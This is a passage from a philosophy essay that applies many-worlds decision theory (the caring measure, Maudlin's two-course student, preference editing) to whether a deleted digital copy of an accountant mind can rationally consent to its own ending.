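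Copies have one advantage over Carroll's loser, which is that the original is in the same building and could compensate the copy by spending some of its wages on another week of computer time for it. The copy would have to receive this compensation before 6 p.m.

Price doubts that reason requires anyone to make this kind of trade even beforehand. He prefers Greaves's caring measure to Saunders's uncertainty because it takes seriously the fact that every outcome is real, and because he thinks it needn't depend on disputes about personal identity. But he gives it only "two cheers" because he doesn't think a rational agent has to maximise the weighted sum of its successors' benefits. If all the branches are real, an agent can have preferences about the whole set of them, including how evenly good and bad fortune are spread across them.

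His example is a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will leaves six children better off and none worse off, but many people would think it worse because it is unjust. A many-worlds believer might likewise refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum just so that others can gain a little. Such a person would turn down some bets that the caring measure recommends, but might still buy a lottery ticket, since each losing successor gives up only a trivial sum.

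Price also asks why weight should count. In a single world, we can ignore the unlucky patient who loses both legs because we are nearly sure that he will never exist. In many worlds he certainly exists, so we can't ignore him for that reason.

Greaves disputed the comparison to justice in a 2007 panel discussion. She argued that sharing money among children affects several people, most of whom aren't the person deciding, whereas all the people in one's future branches are oneself. She added that people routinely accept pain now for a benefit to themselves later, as they do at the dentist. Price replies that a decision should rest on what the agent cares about when making it, and that nothing requires the agent to care about its successors as if they were a single person.

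Greaves's reply shows that the accountant can reasonably add up gains and losses across its successors, but Price argues more convincingly that it doesn't have to. An accountant that refused to let any successor end after ten hours would not be reasoning incorrectly, so the copy can't defend the agreement by saying that any rational mind would have signed it. The agreement also differs from a visit to the dentist, because the patient will later enjoy the healthy tooth, while the copy at 6 p.m. will never enjoy the original's evening.

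### The student who wants to do both courses

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* also discusses an imaginary student from the philosopher Tim Maudlin's criticism of Wallace. She wants to study both physics and history full-time, so she tosses a quantum coin and studies physics in one branch and history in another. Maudlin thinks Wallace's axioms don't allow for someone who cares about other branches in this way.

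Suppose the student values each course at 10. Tossing the coin is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as choosing either course. A weighted average can never be higher than the highest value in it, so someone who maximises a weighted average cannot strictly prefer the coin. But the student does prefer it, because she wants each course to be taken in some of her branches.

O'Brien replies that a student who really wanted to study both subjects wouldn't be satisfied, because each successor would study only one. He borrows Carroll's point that one successor's gain doesn't make up for another's loss.

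Who is right depends on what the student wants. If she wants someone with her talents to pursue each subject, the coin achieves that. It doesn't help if she wants to understand how Newton's physics grew out of the politics of his time, because one person has to study both subjects to do that. The same distinction applies to the accountant. Copying satisfies a wish that the tax return get done while a mind like its own enjoys a free day, but not the copy's wish, at 5 p.m., to hear the concert that evening.

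### Three attitudes the copy might have

When the copy says it is at peace with its deletion, it could mean that it expects to live on as the original, that it is glad the original will live on, or that it doesn't mind its own life ending. These are easy to confuse, but the many-worlds arguments treat them very differently.

The arguments don't support a copy's expectation that it will wake up as the original, because the original is only its sibling. The expectation is a factual mistake, and the copy's earlier agreement can't correct it.

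Being glad for the original involves no such mistake. Greaves writes about people's concern for their own successors, but Price argues that a caring measure can apply to anyone whose welfare matters to the person deciding. He imagines creatures so short-lived that every decision is like one we make on our deathbeds. They could still prefer some futures to others and act on those preferences, and decision theory would still apply to them. In another example, a man is choosing what will make a group of children happiest when he learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. The news needn't change his choice, because he already cared about all of them.

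By the late afternoon the copy is much like one of those short-lived creatures. Suppose it can spend its last ten minutes either tidying its notes or recommending the original for a promotion that a quantum device will award with weight 0.8. It can multiply the value of the original's promotion by 0.8, even though the original isn't its successor. So the copy can be glad for the original consistently with the many-worlds arguments, and if it is glad, it can use them to compare the original's prospects. But the arguments don't require it to care. Being glad for someone else also doesn't remove one's own loss, as parents who die saving a child would probably agree.

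The arguments don't affect the third attitude. A copy can be indifferent to its own ending without believing anything false about branches or successors, and so can a person in a single world who never had a copy. An agent can use the weights to combine what it values in different branches, but not to decide whether to value another day of life. A copy that says it doesn't mind ending because of quantum mechanics may sincerely not mind, but it has given the wrong reason.

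### A copy designed not to mind

An employer could make sure that every copy sincerely didn't mind being deleted. It could edit the accountant at 7:58 to remove any wish to live past the evening, or try out a thousand minds and copy only those that never object, which is roughly what Hanson expects to happen through competition anyway. The accountant would then agree at 7:59, the copy would still agree at 6 p.m., and the original would agree as well. This would satisfy both the reflection principle and diachronic consistency, and nobody would withdraw consent.

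Editing the copy's preferences may remove some of what was wrong with deleting it. The copy doesn't dread deletion, and deletion doesn't thwart any wish to carry on. Someone who thinks a life goes well only to the extent that a person gets what they want could conclude that the copy loses nothing. But that conclusion depends on their theory of what makes a life go well, not on the consistency of the copy's preferences. Someone who thinks good days are worth having whether or not one wanted them beforehand will say the copy loses as many as an unedited copy would.

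Consistency isn't enough to choose between these views, because the employer could just as easily have produced a copy that wanted to live for ever, and its preferences would have been equally steady from morning to evening. Price says that rationality may govern what people choose given their preferences, but not the preferences themselves. The man in Greaves's example who doesn't care about his own future is also consistent.

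The copy's calm is also poor evidence that deletion is harmless. If an employer has edited a copy to say that it doesn't object to deletion, it will say so whether or not it has anything to lose. An unedited copy's answer would be better evidence, particularly if the employer had asked at 5 p.m. and been willing to keep it running.
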